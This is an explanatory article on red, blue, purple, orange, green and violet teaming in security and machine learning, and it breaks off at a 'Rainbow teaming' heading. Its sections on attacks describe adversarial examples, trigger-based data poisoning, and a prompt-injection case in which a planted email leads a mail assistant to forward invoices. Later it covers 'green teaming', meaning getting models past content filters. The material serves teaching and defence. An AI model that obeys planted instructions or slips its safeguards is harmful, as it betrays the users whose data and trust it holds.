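# Colour teams for securing machine learning models during development

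## Where do security colour teams come from?

Colour teams divide security work among people according to what they do to a system. A red team attacks the system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses. A blue team defends it, detects attacks and proposes protections. A yellow team builds it. Practitioners use mixed colours when two of these teams work together: purple for red and blue, orange for red and yellow, and green for blue and yellow. A white team sets the rules of an exercise, oversees it and judges the results. Red and blue came to computing from the military, while yellow, orange and green date from a 2017 conference talk. In 2021, Kalin, Noever and Ciolino proposed a version for machine learning, in which software gets its behaviour from data instead of from rules a programmer writes.

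### From war games to computer networks

Practising against a live opponent is much older than computers. Caffrey (2000), in *Toward a History-Based Doctrine for Wargaming*, traces the modern war game to Baron von Reisswitz, a Prussian war counsellor who in 1811 built a table model of real terrain and used blocks for military units. Players gave their orders to an umpire, who worked out casualties from tables and dice and told each player only what a commander in that position would have known. Helmuth von Moltke, later chief of staff of the Prussian army, used the game to test real plans. Once his students had agreed on how to repel an invasion, he split them into two equal teams and had one play the invader. According to Caffrey, he reasoned that a plan that could beat some of Prussia's best strategists would probably beat the enemy's too.

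The war games depended on an umpire whom the players could not overrule. Kaiser Wilhelm II liked to take part, and he began by announcing what he considered the perfect battle plan. Everyone then wanted to be on his team, which always won.

During the Cold War, American planners used red for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. The US military helped popularise the practice by having designated "enemy" teams challenge its strategies and defences, according to WTOP's *Red teaming, the Cold War-era tactic now used to test cybersecurity defenses* (2026), which credits the World Economic Forum for the history. Some of these exercises were more about politics than battle. In the mid-1950s, two divisions of the RAND Corporation, a think tank that advised the military, built competing versions of a "Cold War Game". One division tried and failed to fit human behaviour into game theory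 matrices. The social scientists in the other division did much better, and *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes how their version spread to universities and the State Department.

A well-known early case in computer security is Eligible Receiver 97, an exercise that the US Defense Department ran in June 1997. A red team from the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, played North Korean, Iranian and Cuban forces trying to make the US change its policies towards their countries. A blue team from several agencies had to recommend responses. In *Eligible Receiver 97*, Martelle (2018) drew on declassified documents and an earlier history by Fred Kaplan to describe three phases. The red team first staged mock attacks on civilian infrastructure, especially the power grids and emergency phone lines of eight American cities. It then attacked the military's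 telephone, fax and computer networks to make it harder for generals to see what was going on. In the third phase, which earlier accounts had left out, role-players took hostages and hijacked a ship at sea.

The attackers used off-the-shelf equipment and tools that were commonly available on the internet. Keith Abernethy, the red team's chief targeting officer, said afterwards that the blue team was on the run by the third day and that his side had used only about 30% of what it could have. This is an attacker's estimate of his own success, and the government released parts of the record only with heavy redactions. The Pentagon acted on the result, and in December 1998 it set up its first joint cyber command, which later grew into US Cyber Command. By then real intruders had broken into Defense Department systems, in an incident code-named SOLAR SUNRISE. The *Solar Sunrise* briefing concluded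 that the incident confirmed the exercise's findings, including that intrusion detection was insufficient. The exercise's summary slides, *Eligible Receiver 97-1*, list both red teams and the validation of solutions to the lessons learned for later exercises, because the planners wanted to test whether the fixes worked as well as find weaknesses.

Attackers and defenders both have a stake in the outcome of an exercise, so somebody neutral has to run it. The white team does this job, as the umpire did for Reisswitz. According to *White Team*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the white team helps set the rules of engagement and the measures of success, scores the other teams, and ensures that the exercise does not disrupt the defenders' real work. It also normally draws the lessons afterwards. NIST also uses the name for the few insiders who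 know in advance about an unannounced red team test and keep it within its agreed scope.

"Blue team" also has two senses. In the first, given in NIST's *blue team*, the group defends an organisation's systems against mock attackers over a significant period, in realistic conditions and under a referee. In the second, the group examines a customer's network for weaknesses and recommends protections, often before a red team arrives.

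Red and blue teams that only compete can withhold information the other side needs. Dale (2019), in *Red, Blue and Purple Teams*, called the adversarial relationship outdated and argued for a collaborative purple team. In a typical purple session, the red team openly runs a chosen attack, the blue team checks whether its tools detected it and adjusts them, and the red team repeats the attack until the tools detect it reliably. A defender quoted by SC Media called this an "open-book exercise". People disagree about whether purple should be a team at all. Miessler, in *The Difference Between Red, Blue, and Purple Teams*, compares a red team that will not work with the blue team to waiters who refuse to carry food to the tables. He argues that the restaurant should get its waiters to do their job rather than add another group to do it for them.

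### Builders join the scheme

Purple teams were a popular topic at Black Hat, a large security conference in Las Vegas, in July 2017. eSecurity Planet reported from the event in *The Next Generation of Red and Blue Security Testing is Purple Team* (2017). In a 25-minute talk at the same conference, April Wright, a security and compliance manager at the telecoms company Verizon, argued that the colour teams left out the people who write the software.

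In *Orange is the new purple*, Wright (2017) complained that security staff and builders have different goals. Security staff want to create software securely, maintain it properly, prove its protection and document everything. Builders want to get to market fast, with correct and well-optimised code and few defects. Both sets of goals are reasonable, but a builder can meet all of theirs and still ship something that is easy to break into. The separation also leaves security staff less informed. Wright noted that they often do not know which applications and libraries are in use, although the builders do. Teams also tend to fix bugs after they are found, when they could have prevented them.

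Purple teaming does not address this problem, because the red and blue teams it combines are both security staff. In a keynote in South Africa the following year, Wright said that purple teams find bugs without discussing why the bugs exist or teaching the developers anything, as reported in *Mix red, blue and yellow to create secure software* (Malinga, 2018). She therefore gave the builders their own colour, yellow, and mixed it with red and blue.

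The orange team combines the red team ("breakers") with the yellow team (builders). The red team shows the yellow team how current attacks work and remains available for questions, until the builders treat resistance to attack as part of correctness. One tool for this is the misuse case. A builder normally starts from a use case, such as an administrator who needs to change a user's password. In the corresponding misuse case, an ordinary user wants to change somebody else's password, and the software passes only if that user cannot. Wright expected the red team to find fewer of the same bugs over time.

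Green is "guardians" with builders, and its business is mostly visibility. When something goes wrong, the blue team has to work out what the intruder did, and it can do so only if the software kept a record. Wright put it in terms of forensics and incident response, the work of reconstructing an attack and limiting the damage: a green team is useful when it helps to make software that supplies good information for that work. Her goals for green were these:

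- Builders write logs in a standard form, with more of the detail that defenders need.
- The software keeps thorough audit trails, records of who did what and when.
- The teams close gaps in detection, meaning attacks that would leave no trace in anything the blue team monitors.
- Defenders watch code more closely where they already know it to be insecure.
- The software gives a better view of its own inner workings, and it connects to the blue team's security tools and automation.

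In a longer version of the talk for DefCamp, another security conference, Wright added "better operational capabilities". The goals hardly include repair, and the fourth even implies that some known weaknesses will stay in the product for a while. This is a narrower job than the one Kalin, Noever and Ciolino later gave the green team in machine learning, where the team also logs the remedies.

Wright said that orange and green teaming "do not need to be formal activities", and she did not ask companies to hire anyone. She did want a written checklist for each phase of a project. Security staff would give it to the project managers as requirements for launch, and would have to approve each phase before the next could start. To win over management, she argued that a bug that costs $1 to fix while the team is still writing requirements may cost $50 during development, $500 during testing and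 millions if an attacker finds it first. These round numbers are illustrations, not measurements. Wright diagnosed a problem and gave sensible advice, but her slides contain no before-and-after figures from a company that had tried orange or green teams.

The scheme became better known as a picture. Louis Cremen, a developer who had moved into security, arranged red, blue and yellow as primary colours on a wheel, with purple, orange and green between them and white standing for management, compliance and policy. Ordina's *The Color Wheel of Information Security* adds homely examples of the mixtures at work. Under orange, developers tell the testers which parts of an application they feel least sure about, and the testers dig there. Under green, incident responders say which log entries they missed during the last investigation, and developers point out hooks in the system that the blue team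 never knew existed. Cremen, like Wright, thought of the mixed colours as something existing staff do together and not as full-time posts. (Ordina dates the wheel to 2020. But in HackerNoon's *Introducing the InfoSec colour wheel* Cremen refers to Wright's 2017 talk as having taken place "last year", which points to 2018.)

### Building a model, and attacking it

Like Wright's yellow team, a yellow team in machine learning writes code, but much of its product's behaviour comes from the data.

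To build a spam filter, for example, a team first gathers data, perhaps a few million old messages, each labelled as spam or not spam. The model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, a program runs messages through the model, compares its answers with the labels, and adjusts the parameters slightly to bring the answers closer to the labels. If f(x; θ) is the model's answer to message x with parameters θ, and y is the right label, the program searches for values of θ that make the average error between f(x; θ) and y small over the whole collection. During evaluation, the team tests the model on messages kept out of training, since a model can do well on familiar messages by memorising them. In deployment, the model goes into a product and receives mail from strangers, some of whom want it to fail. The stages usually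 form a loop, because users' complaints about the deployed filter become data for the next version.

Large language models, which produce text one word fragment at a time, pass through the same stages. In their first round of training, the "label" is the next fragment of an existing text. Later rounds use examples of good answers and ratings of answers.

Attackers can get in at each stage. Public catalogues such as ATT&CK and ATLAS, both from the American non-profit MITRE, divide attackers' methods into many narrow categories, but five broad classes are enough to start with.

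An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a model get it wrong. The change is often too small for a person to notice. Given a photograph x of a stop sign, the attacker looks for a change δ, no larger than some small limit ε, that stops the model from classifying x + δ as a stop sign. Small changes can be enough because their effects add up across many inputs. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each of 10,000 pixel values by a weight of size 0.01 and sums the results into a score. An attacker who knows the weights can shift every pixel by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction lowers the score. No single pixel visibly changes, but the score falls by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, which may be enough for the model to classify the stop sign as a speed limit sign.

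Data poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker plants or alters training data so that the model learns something its builders did not intend. A spammer who opens thousands of mail accounts and marks his own advertisements as "not spam" is poisoning the filter's next version. A more careful spammer ties the effect to a trigger, so that only messages with a certain odd phrase get through. The filter then does well on ordinary test messages, so evaluation does not reveal the poisoning.

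In model extraction, an attacker copies a model by collecting its answers. A rival company could send a translation service a million sentences and train its own model on the sentences and their translations, without breaking into a server. In training-data extraction, the attacker tries to recover the data the model was trained on. Language models memorise some passages word for word, so an attacker who types the opening lines of a private email may get the rest back, including a phone number.

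In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions into text that a language model will read. For example, an attacker might send an email instructing the assistant that summarises a user's mail to forward the last ten invoices to an outside address. The model receives the user's request and the attacker's email as one run of text, with no reliable marker of whose instructions to follow, so it may send the invoices.

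Such weaknesses are awkward for a team used to ordinary software, where a programmer can usually locate the faulty code and correct it. If a web application lets an ordinary user change somebody else's password, a programmer can find where the check is missing, add it, and write a test that fails if the check is ever removed. The stop-sign classifier has no faulty line to correct, because its mistake comes from the combined effect of all its weights, none of which is wrong by itself. The team can add altered signs to the data and train again, but retraining changes parameters throughout the model and may spoil answers that used to be right. Even if the old attack now fails, some other small change to the sign might work, and nobody can try them all. A language model that picks its words partly at random is also difficult to test because the same prompt can succeed on one attempt and fail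 on the next.

Some weaknesses in an AI product, though, are in the code around the model. The mail assistant could forward those invoices only because a programmer had let it send mail without asking anyone. A few lines of ordinary code requiring the user's confirmation would give the user a chance to stop the theft, even if the model followed the planted instruction every time.

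## How is a machine learning team divided by colour?

In *Color Teams for Machine Learning Development*, Kalin, Noever and Ciolino (2021) took Louis Cremen's colour wheel for software and assigned every colour except white to the people who make a machine learning model. The paper is a short proposal without experiments and names no company that had tried the scheme. They start from the difficulty of explaining large models. Working out why a model gave a particular answer takes a lot of computing or a long wait, so nobody can check its answers one by one for trouble. They conclude that a team needs some people to build a baseline model, some to attack it and some to defend it, and that all of them should be at work before the model reaches customers.

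Kalin and Noever had used this three-way split before. *Systematic Attack Surface Reduction for Deployed Sentiment Analysis Models* (Kalin, Noever and Dozier, 2020) proposed a "Build, Attack, and Defend" architecture for securing models already in use that judge the tone of a text. The 2021 paper applies the split during development, assigns building to yellow, attacking to red and defending to blue, and adds the mixed colours.

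### Six teams

The paper describes each team in about a paragraph, mostly by its duties. It does not set out formal inputs and outputs, so those below are inferred from its remarks on who uses whose work.

| Team | Duties | Works from | Hands over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow | Builds, trains and deploys the model | Customer requirements, data, blue's proposals | A first working model, later a deployed one |
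| Red | Attacks the model through its architecture, its data or the way it is deployed | Yellow's model, knowledge of published attacks | A list of exploits that work, sometimes with ideas for avoiding them |
| Blue | Finds protections against known exploits | Red's list | Solutions for yellow to implement, such as a different library, architecture or dataset |
| Orange | Teaches builders about attacks and sets up safer ways of working | Red's knowledge, yellow's current practice | Training, processes, robust design patterns |
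| Purple | Turns attacks into defence strategies and improves orange's processes | Red's results, blue's solutions | Standard attacks for testing, defence strategies |
| Green | Builds protections into the data and the model, and assesses the risk that remains | Orange's patterns, purple's attacks and strategies | A hardened model, a judgement on outstanding risks |

An orange team changes how builders work on the current model and the next one, for example by teaching them to check where a dataset came from. A purple team, which can seem similar, studies the red team's attacks on a particular model to work out what would have stopped them.

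The green team's role changed more than any other colour's in the move to machine learning. In Wright's scheme, the green team mostly helps defenders see what the software is doing, through better logs and detection. In the similar scheme Cremen described in HackerNoon, a defender joins the programmers at the start of a round of work and tells them what to monitor. In Kalin and colleagues' scheme, the green team helps to choose the data and architecture, devise protections against specific attacks, and keep improving the model until release.

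The bigger job is reasonable because repairing a model may require new data and another round of training, which somebody has to plan for early. The 2021 paper calls for someone to watch the deployed model for attacks, which was Wright's original task, but doesn't assign this to any colour.

The group did not use "green" consistently either. *Automating Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (Kalin, Noever and colleagues, March 2021) uses "green team" for the combination of red and blue techniques, which is purple on the colour wheel.

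### One model through six steps

The proposal has six steps (strategy, design, development, testing, deployment and maintenance), but it does not follow one example through all of them. The March paper can supply most of such an example, because it reports small experiments with a classifier that sorts vehicles in aerial photographs into nine classes.

**Strategy.** The team decides how it will build and maintain the model, and discusses security as part of that decision. The paper borrows this approach from DevSecOps, in which software developers think about security each time they choose a library or a data structure, and calls the machine learning equivalent MLSecOps. For the vehicle classifier, the team might ask who would want to hide a lorry from it and how accurate the customer needs it to be.

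**Design.** The green and yellow teams choose the data and the architecture together. The March experiments used MobileNetV2, a compact image model that anyone can download. Kalin and colleagues warn that when a team deploys a public model, attackers already have its architecture and weights, so they can prepare attacks on their own copy. The data offered some help because each photograph came with a matching infrared image, and a vehicle under a sheet printed with a misleading pattern still gives off heat.

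During development, the yellow team trains the model. The paper discusses project management at this stage but gives no colour a more specific task. Software teams often break work into "stories", short descriptions of one piece of work. The paper cites an analysis in which machine learning teams had more trouble finishing their stories than other teams, and the stories that succeeded had descriptive titles, clear labels and a measurable definition of "done". A security test would fit well into such a definition, though the paper does not suggest one. For example, the team could agree that training is finished only when a certain attack fools the model on fewer than one image in ten.

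**Testing.** At this stage, the teams hand work to each other. The purple team puts together a set of standard attacks, much as programmers keep a standard set of tests, and the green team works out protections against them. The March experiments used six attacks from a public library called Foolbox. One of the simplest, the fast gradient sign method, shifts every pixel by one small step, as in the stop-sign example. Projected gradient descent takes many such steps and after each one brings the image back within a fixed limit, so the total change stays small.

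The group trained six versions of the classifier: one on ordinary visible images, one each on their red, green and blue channels, one on grey images and one on infrared. They then prepared attacks using one kind of image and tried them on all six versions. The infrared model resisted the two simplest attacks when the attacker had prepared them on another channel. In that case the team only has to switch models, but an attacker who learns of the switch can prepare the next attack on infrared images. The other four attacks required changes to the training or the architecture, which the group left to future work.

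The infrared model was also the least accurate of the six. It classified 73.6% of the test images correctly, compared with 76.4% for the visible-light model and 79.8% for the best one. If the customer had required 75%, the team would have had to ship a different model and leave it exposed to attack. Under the 2021 proposal, if the fixes would keep a model from meeting its performance targets, the team passes the attacks on to a review board as risks. Kalin and colleagues do not explain who sits on the board, what evidence it receives or whether it can stop a release.

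Standard attacks make models easier to compare, but a purple team whose standard attacks all reach the model by the same route could pass a model that fails easily on another. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) covers 6,830 attack attempts on 13 models, in which the attackers' instructions could take either of two routes, or "surfaces". Neither route was consistently more dangerous. A statistical model that let the route's effect differ between tested models fit the results much better than one that assumed the same effect for all of them. The more flexible version had 12 more parameters, so the usual measure of improved fit would be around 12 if the differences were only noise, but it was 1,036.4.

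**Deployment.** Green "adjudicates the outstanding risks" and prepares a release candidate, the version that will be released unless someone finds a reason to stop it. The release documentation includes the known exploits and their risks. This step also includes late fixes, such as requiring a particular version of a software package or processing incoming data more safely.

During maintenance, after the model's release, the team watches for drift, a change in the incoming data that makes the training data a poor guide. A vehicle classifier trained on summer photographs might do badly in snow. When the data drift, the team retrains and redeploys the model. The authors also want the team to watch for attacks and keep a running list of exploits, so that it can recognise attackers and ban them. They point out that a security patch in machine learning "may look a lot like a new model", so every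 patch needs testing like one.

The six steps include no separate step for data, where poisoning starts, and nobody is responsible for taking an old model out of service. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) uses seven stages that include both data and retirement, and calls for a dedicated blue team to work alongside the red team until the system is retired.

### Machines, staff and time

Making a model harder to attack takes resources that the team also needs to make it work. The authors list four common shortages: general computing, graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most of the calculation in training), time and staff. The green team adds to the demand for all four. One common protection, adversarial training, mixes examples altered by an attack into the training data. If the attack takes ten steps, the model must run forwards and backwards ten times to make each example and once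 more to learn from it, so training takes about eleven times as much computation as usual. The March paper ended with the question of how to avoid retraining for every new kind of attack, which the later paper does not answer.

The practical advice is general. Teams should weigh the extra robustness against its cost and ration GPU time between jobs. Organisations with security concerns should run their own GPUs, because renting powerful ones in the cloud was prohibitively expensive. The authors suggest tracking computing time, GPU time and staff time, and they give no typical figures for any of them. (Their definition of computing time already includes GPU time, so a team should not add the two together.)

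A team might also ask whether it needs a hardened model at all. Raff, Benaroch and Farris point out in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that current protections are costly and make models less accurate, and that other design choices may deal with the risk. If an analyst looks at every photograph before anyone acts on it, the vehicle classifier probably doesn't need adversarial training. The green team in the 2021 paper has no step for asking this, and its duties all push it towards improving the model.

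The paper allows people to belong to more than one team, and in a small organisation one person with the right knowledge can be the whole orange team. It also recommends that everyone learn what the other colours do. A company with four engineers could have two build, one attack and one defend. The attacker would occasionally teach the builders, which is orange work. The attacker and defender would review the results together as the purple team, and the defender would help a builder change the training data as the green team. The paper identifies yellow as the likely bottleneck because writing the initial code takes so long, but it calls this bottleneck "theoretical" and leaves measuring each team's steps to future work. According to the paper, organisations can also adopt the scheme in pieces.

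Near its end, the paper suggests that the two teams keep matching records and that each colour have a formal framework like MITRE ATT&CK. In its one example, red "catalogs successful attacks based on the vulnerability", while green "logs the appropriate remediation or response". The paper does not specify what goes into an entry, how anyone connects a remedy to its attack, or who checks that the remedy works. The expected benefit is mainly in staffing, as the records might help people rotate between colours and manage their time.

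### The modified Drake equation

The green team also has to assess how risky a model is. The paper recommends doing this with a statistical model "like the modified Drake equation", which its authors had published earlier in 2021.

The astronomer Frank Drake's original equation estimates how many civilisations in our galaxy are sending radio signals we could detect. It multiplies the number of stars that form each year by the fraction of stars with planets, the number of habitable planets around each of those stars, and the fractions of such planets on which life, intelligence and radio technology appear. The last factor is the number of years a civilisation keeps broadcasting. Most of the factors are guesses, but the units work out because stars per year multiplied by years gives a number of civilisations.

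Kalin, Noever and colleagues (2021), in *A Modified Drake Equation for Assessing Adversarial Risk to Machine Learning Models*, kept the form and replaced the astronomy:

N = R × f_p × n_e × f_l × f_i × f_c × L

In the paper, N is the number of successful adversarial attacks on a model. The table gives the other factors, with the paper's scores for T5, a language model from Google.

| Factor | Meaning | How the authors scored it | T5 |
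|---|---|---|---|
| R | Size of the organisation behind the model | Number of authors | 9 |
| f_p | How public the model is | 0 if unpublished, 0.5 if published but closed, 1 if open source | 1 |
| n_e | Size of the model | Steps from 0 to 1, by number of parameters | 0.8 |
| f_l | "Learning ratio", meant to reflect how well the model has been trained | Steps from 0 to 1, relative to the best performance in its category | 1 |
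| f_i | Supervision and quality control of the inputs | 0 to 1, by whether the training data are large and diverse | 1 |
| f_c | Share of queries that give an outsider useful answers | 0 to 1, by estimated query rate | 1 |
| L | How long attackers can query without consequences | Years in public | 2 |

T5 scored the highest of the seven models tried, with N = 9 × 1 × 0.8 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 2 = 14.4. VGG19, an older image classifier, scored 7.2, and GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020, scored 5.81.

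N is not a probability, because it can exceed 1. It is also hard to read as a number of attacks. Drake multiplied a yearly rate by a number of years, which gives a count, but R here is a number of authors, so N is in something like author-years. Adding one author to the T5 paper would raise its score from 14.4 to 16. If N were the average number of successful attacks, and the attacks were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − e^(−N), or about 31% for MobileNetV2, which scores 0.375. But the authors did not count any real attacks, so nobody knows how many a score of 14.4 corresponds to.

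The ranking also has problems that matter to a green team comparing two designs. Better data raise the score, even though Kalin and colleagues list more diverse training data among the known defences. If a team collected a larger and more varied dataset and MobileNetV2's f_i rose from 0.5 to 1, N would double.

An unpublished model always scores zero, because f_p is zero. The paper includes its authors' own "MyModel" as an example and explains that outsiders cannot attack a model that nobody has deployed. That is fair, but the green team is supposed to use the equation during development, when every candidate is unpublished. The team would have to enter the values it expects after release, which the paper does not mention.

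Openness also counts twice in N, because the scores for f_p and f_c have a correlation of 1.000 across the seven models. GPT-3, a closed model, scored 0.5 on both factors, which cut its N to a quarter of what it would have been with 1 on both.

We can learn little about attackers from the paper's analysis of its scores. The paper reports that f_l has the strongest correlation with N (0.735), and explains this by saying that more people try to attack the most popular models. But N is the product of f_l and six other numbers, most of them estimates, so the correlation reflects those estimates. The paper also remarks that newer, larger architectures came out as less vulnerable, but in its table the second-largest model ranked first, and size had a positive correlation with N of 0.669.

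Kalin and colleagues call the equation a heuristic and say that they wanted to explore the practical factors more than to offer a new risk model. They also ask how anyone would quantify the factors, and what to do if some of them are strongly correlated. The factors make a reasonable list of questions for a design meeting, such as how much outsiders will know about the model and how long somebody can query it before the team notices. But multiplying them adds nothing, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* gives a further reason to distrust the equation, because the same feature of an attack can matter a great deal for one model and hardly at all for another.

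### Overlapping duties and green's conflict of interest

Kalin and colleagues say that colour teams give people "clear responsibility". This is mostly true for red, but responsibility for defence is much less clear. Blue introduces solutions for yellow to implement. Purple develops strategies for protecting the model and its data, and is responsible for keeping models robust. Green develops "strategies and solutions" against the attacks that purple recommends. Blue and green both help to choose datasets and architectures, orange is supposed to make them more robust, and yellow is "solely responsible" for creating the model. If a known attack succeeds after release, each of these teams could reasonably say that another team was responsible for preventing it.

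This division seems to suggest an order in which blue proposes a protection, purple checks it against the attacks, and green builds it into the model if it works. That order would be sensible and fits most of the paper, but the paper never states it. In the company with four engineers, the overlap hardly matters because they can easily agree on who does what. In a larger company, each finding needs a named owner, or it can go unaddressed because each of the three teams assumes that another is dealing with it.

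A more serious problem is that green judges its own work. It designs the protections, tries to meet the performance targets, and then judges the risks that its protections leave. If green decides that nobody can fix a certain attack without missing the target, its work on that attack is over and the release can go ahead. Green knows the most about how hard the fix would be, but it also has the most to gain from overestimating the difficulty. Even honest engineers may be too generous towards a protection that took them three weeks to build.

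The rest of the organisation may not push back. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) note in *Organization Matters* that reputational risk gives organisations strong reasons not to disclose red-team results. Writing in HackerNoon, Cremen was blunter about what tends to happen after the red team breaks something and the blue team complains: "Yellow ignores it. Management hides it."

Earlier versions of the scheme had some protection against this. Cremen's wheel includes a neutral white team, and Wright wanted security staff to approve each phase of a project. The 2021 paper has no white team. Its review board might do the same job, but the paper mentions the board in only one sentence, under testing. Under deployment, the green team adjudicates the risks, and the paper doesn't explain how the two roles fit together.

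Green can still contribute to the assessment, because its engineers are well placed to explain why an attack still works and what a better fix would require, but red should rerun the attack. Someone who did not build the fix and does not have to meet the release date should separately decide whether customers should have to accept the remaining risk. In a small company, this might be a manager from another project. That person should get the evidence directly from red, because a summary written by green would reintroduce the same conflict of interest.

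## What else do green, violet and purple teaming mean in AI?

AI researchers also use the colour names for work that has little to do with the colour wheel. A paper on "green teaming" may not mention repairs, and in some papers a colour refers to an exercise or a program instead of a group of people.

Even red and blue teaming can mean different things. In *From Promise to Peril* (2025), the teams attack and defend computer systems, as in ordinary security, and use language models as tools. Blue teams, for example, have begun using them to pull together threat reports, write up incidents and look for root causes. In Kalin and colleagues' scheme, by contrast, the model is the target of the attack.

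### Green teaming for beneficial uses

Stapleton, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Seeing Seeds Beyond Weeds*, coined "green teaming" for getting past a model's content filter for a beneficial purpose. Companies train their models to avoid certain material, such as hate speech and talk of suicide. The paper argues that this material is risky but not always harmful, because the harm depends on who uses it and for what. A filter that looks only at the content therefore blocks good uses along with bad ones.

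In one of the paper's three demonstrations, ChatGPT played a person with suicidal thoughts so that people could practise supporting someone in distress. Role play works well for this kind of training, but it normally needs a trained professional, and most online courses offer little beyond multiple-choice questions and fixed dialogues. By default, ChatGPT declined to discuss suicide or gave vague answers. The lead author, who lives with suicidal thoughts, based the simulated patient partly on that experience and partly on clinical training materials.

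Another demonstration used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, to produce faulty programs for beginners to debug. The system favoured bugs that a student's own tests had missed or that the student had struggled with before. For the last demonstration, the group examined an Instagram account whose creators used Midjourney, an image generator, to show anti-LGBTQ politicians in drag.

Only the suicide-support patient clearly fits the paper's definition. OpenAI had no rule against faulty code, but it had trained Codex to write good code, which the paper calls an implicit value. The paper interprets Midjourney's rules as allowing the satirical pictures, while OpenAI's rules at the time would have forbidden them as images of public figures. The examples are more convincing as criticism of how companies decide what a model may produce, which is the paper's other aim. None of them includes figures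 on whether trainees got better at supporting people or students got better at debugging.

Stapleton and colleagues would rather keep filters "loose" than make them perfect. They also suggest that companies could license versions of a model with certain filters relaxed for specific purposes. Licensing looks like the better idea, because a person in crisis can also get past a filter loose enough for a trainer, and the model can't reliably tell the two apart. With a licence, the company at least knows who has the relaxed version and why.

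All of this has only the name in common with the green team that logs remedies. If somebody gets a chatbot to talk about suicide in detail despite its filter, the red team in the 2021 proposal would catalogue the attack and the green team would look for a fix. Stapleton's group could count the same conversation as a success. The group took its techniques from the red-teaming literature, so its green teaming is closer to red teaming than to fixing problems.

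### Violet teaming

Aviv Ovadya proposed violet teaming in a 2023 *Wired* article about the testing of OpenAI's GPT-4. Slides on the US National Academies website quote his definition. A violet team identifies how an AI system might harm an institution or public good, then supports the development of tools that use the same system to defend that institution or good. For example, if a model could flood a town council with fake letters from residents, the violet team might help the council use that model to sort its post.

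Titus and Russell (2023), in *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence*, broadened the idea. Their violet teaming combines the red team's search for weaknesses with the blue team's protections, and makes public benefit a design goal from the start. They call the approach "sociotechnical", meaning that it considers how people and institutions use a technology as well as the technology itself. Testing a model can show that it gives out dangerous information, but not what people will do differently once they have the model. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* similarly criticises AI red teams for concentrating on the model and neglecting the applications and social settings around it.

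In the main example, from biotechnology, a model that designs biological sequences could check for hazards while generating them, so that safety would not depend entirely on someone screening the finished designs. This keeps Ovadya's idea of using a technology against its own risks, but the check is a technical safeguard that a blue or green team could build without giving much thought to society. Titus and Russell also count as violet some work funded by the US defence research agency DARPA to make models resist deception, which stretches the term so far that it seems to cover almost any defence.

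### The violet teaming workshop

Three years later, *Violet Teaming in Practice* (Batalis, Connors and colleagues, 2026) reported that there was still no known case of anyone trying violet teaming. The report, published that November, describes a pilot workshop on an imaginary use of AI in biosurveillance. The idea was to monitor samples from people and the environment for any microbe that might cause disease, whereas ordinary testing looks for a fixed list of known ones.

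The organisers put experts into groups of four or five. As far as possible, each group had a biosurveillance researcher, a technical specialist, someone with experience of government programmes or policy, and a security expert. The groups then followed one imaginary capability through three linked sessions, with about an hour of discussion in each:

- **Benefits.** The groups played a committee advising the US Department of Defense and chose the AI capabilities that would help biosurveillance most.
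- **Misuse.** They played a well-resourced malicious group deciding whether the capability would be worth acquiring.
- **Implementation.** They played government officials who had to put the capability into service, deal with the misuse risks and get past practical obstacles such as funding and data sharing.

In this scenario, the groups decided that the capability would be little use for designing a more dangerous pathogen, which public debate about AI tools had often focused on, and would make a malicious plan more complicated. They were more worried about someone tampering with the surveillance system until officials stopped trusting its warnings. Because the groups were judging one imaginary tool, their conclusion is weak evidence about other biological uses of AI.

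One group considered an intruder who makes the system display a false laboratory result. Better cybersecurity would make this less likely but could not rule it out, so the group added a rule that officials should telephone the laboratory to confirm any result with serious consequences. Like the confirmation step for the mail assistant, the call helps even when the attack on the software has worked. In another case, the group revised a promising proposal after policy experts pointed out that it needed legal powers the agency in the scenario didn't have, a problem that engineers working alone might have discovered only after building it.

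Batalis and colleagues told participants at the start that they would get a chance to fix any problems they found, and thought this made people franker about misuse. That may be true, but it was also easy for participants to be frank, because none of them had a real product or release date to protect.

The misuse scenario left details open, and groups spent time arguing about what to focus on, although the organisers thought these discussions produced the most original ideas. Conversations also wandered when participants lacked background in each other's fields. For future workshops, the organisers suggest an introductory session or fuller reading material.

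The organisers measured no security outcome and did not set out to measure performance or risk. Nobody attacked a working system, installed a fix or repeated an attack. The evidence is what the organisers and their moderators noticed on the day, and no comparison group worked on the same problem in another format. An experienced official might have suggested the phone call at an ordinary meeting. Titus also advised on the workshop's design, so it was not an independent trial of his proposal.

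The organisers see violet teaming as an addition to red and blue teaming. They recommend it for technologies that people will want whatever the risks, when there is enough detail to discuss but still time to change the design. In Kalin and colleagues' six steps, it would fall around strategy and design, where it could give the red team a list of things to test later.

### Purple Llama and automated purple teaming

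Meta's *Announcing Purple Llama* (2023) used "purple" for a set of tools. At launch, these included CyberSec Eval, which tests how often a language model suggests insecure code or helps with cyberattacks, and Llama Guard, a model that screens another model's inputs and outputs. Meta chose purple because the project was meant to cover both attack and defence. But a developer can install Llama Guard without running CyberSec Eval, in which case no one is using attacks to improve the system.

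In *Announcing Purple Llama*, a note on the launch, the software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that the launch material mentioned prompt injection only once, in a 27-page guide to responsible use. He said the guide was incorrect to describe it as an attempt to get round content restrictions. The distinction matters to defenders because a planted email that tells an assistant to forward a user's invoices may contain nothing that a content filter would flag.

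A newer use is closer to the security meaning, but the process is mostly automated. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes "purple-teaming" in which a program searches for prompt injections that work against an AI agent, a language model that can act through tools such as email. The developers then train the agent on the successful attacks so that it learns to ignore them while still finishing the user's task.

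Finding more attacks does not guarantee a better defence. He and colleagues compared two existing attack programs on a small model. One succeeded in 68.75% of its attempts and the other in 33.39%. They trained one copy of the model on each program's attacks, then tried three new attacks on both copies. The strongest new attack worked 47.5% of the time against the copy trained on the more successful program's attacks and 27.5% against the other. They think this is partly because the programs kept rewording the same few tricks.

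### Rainbow teaming

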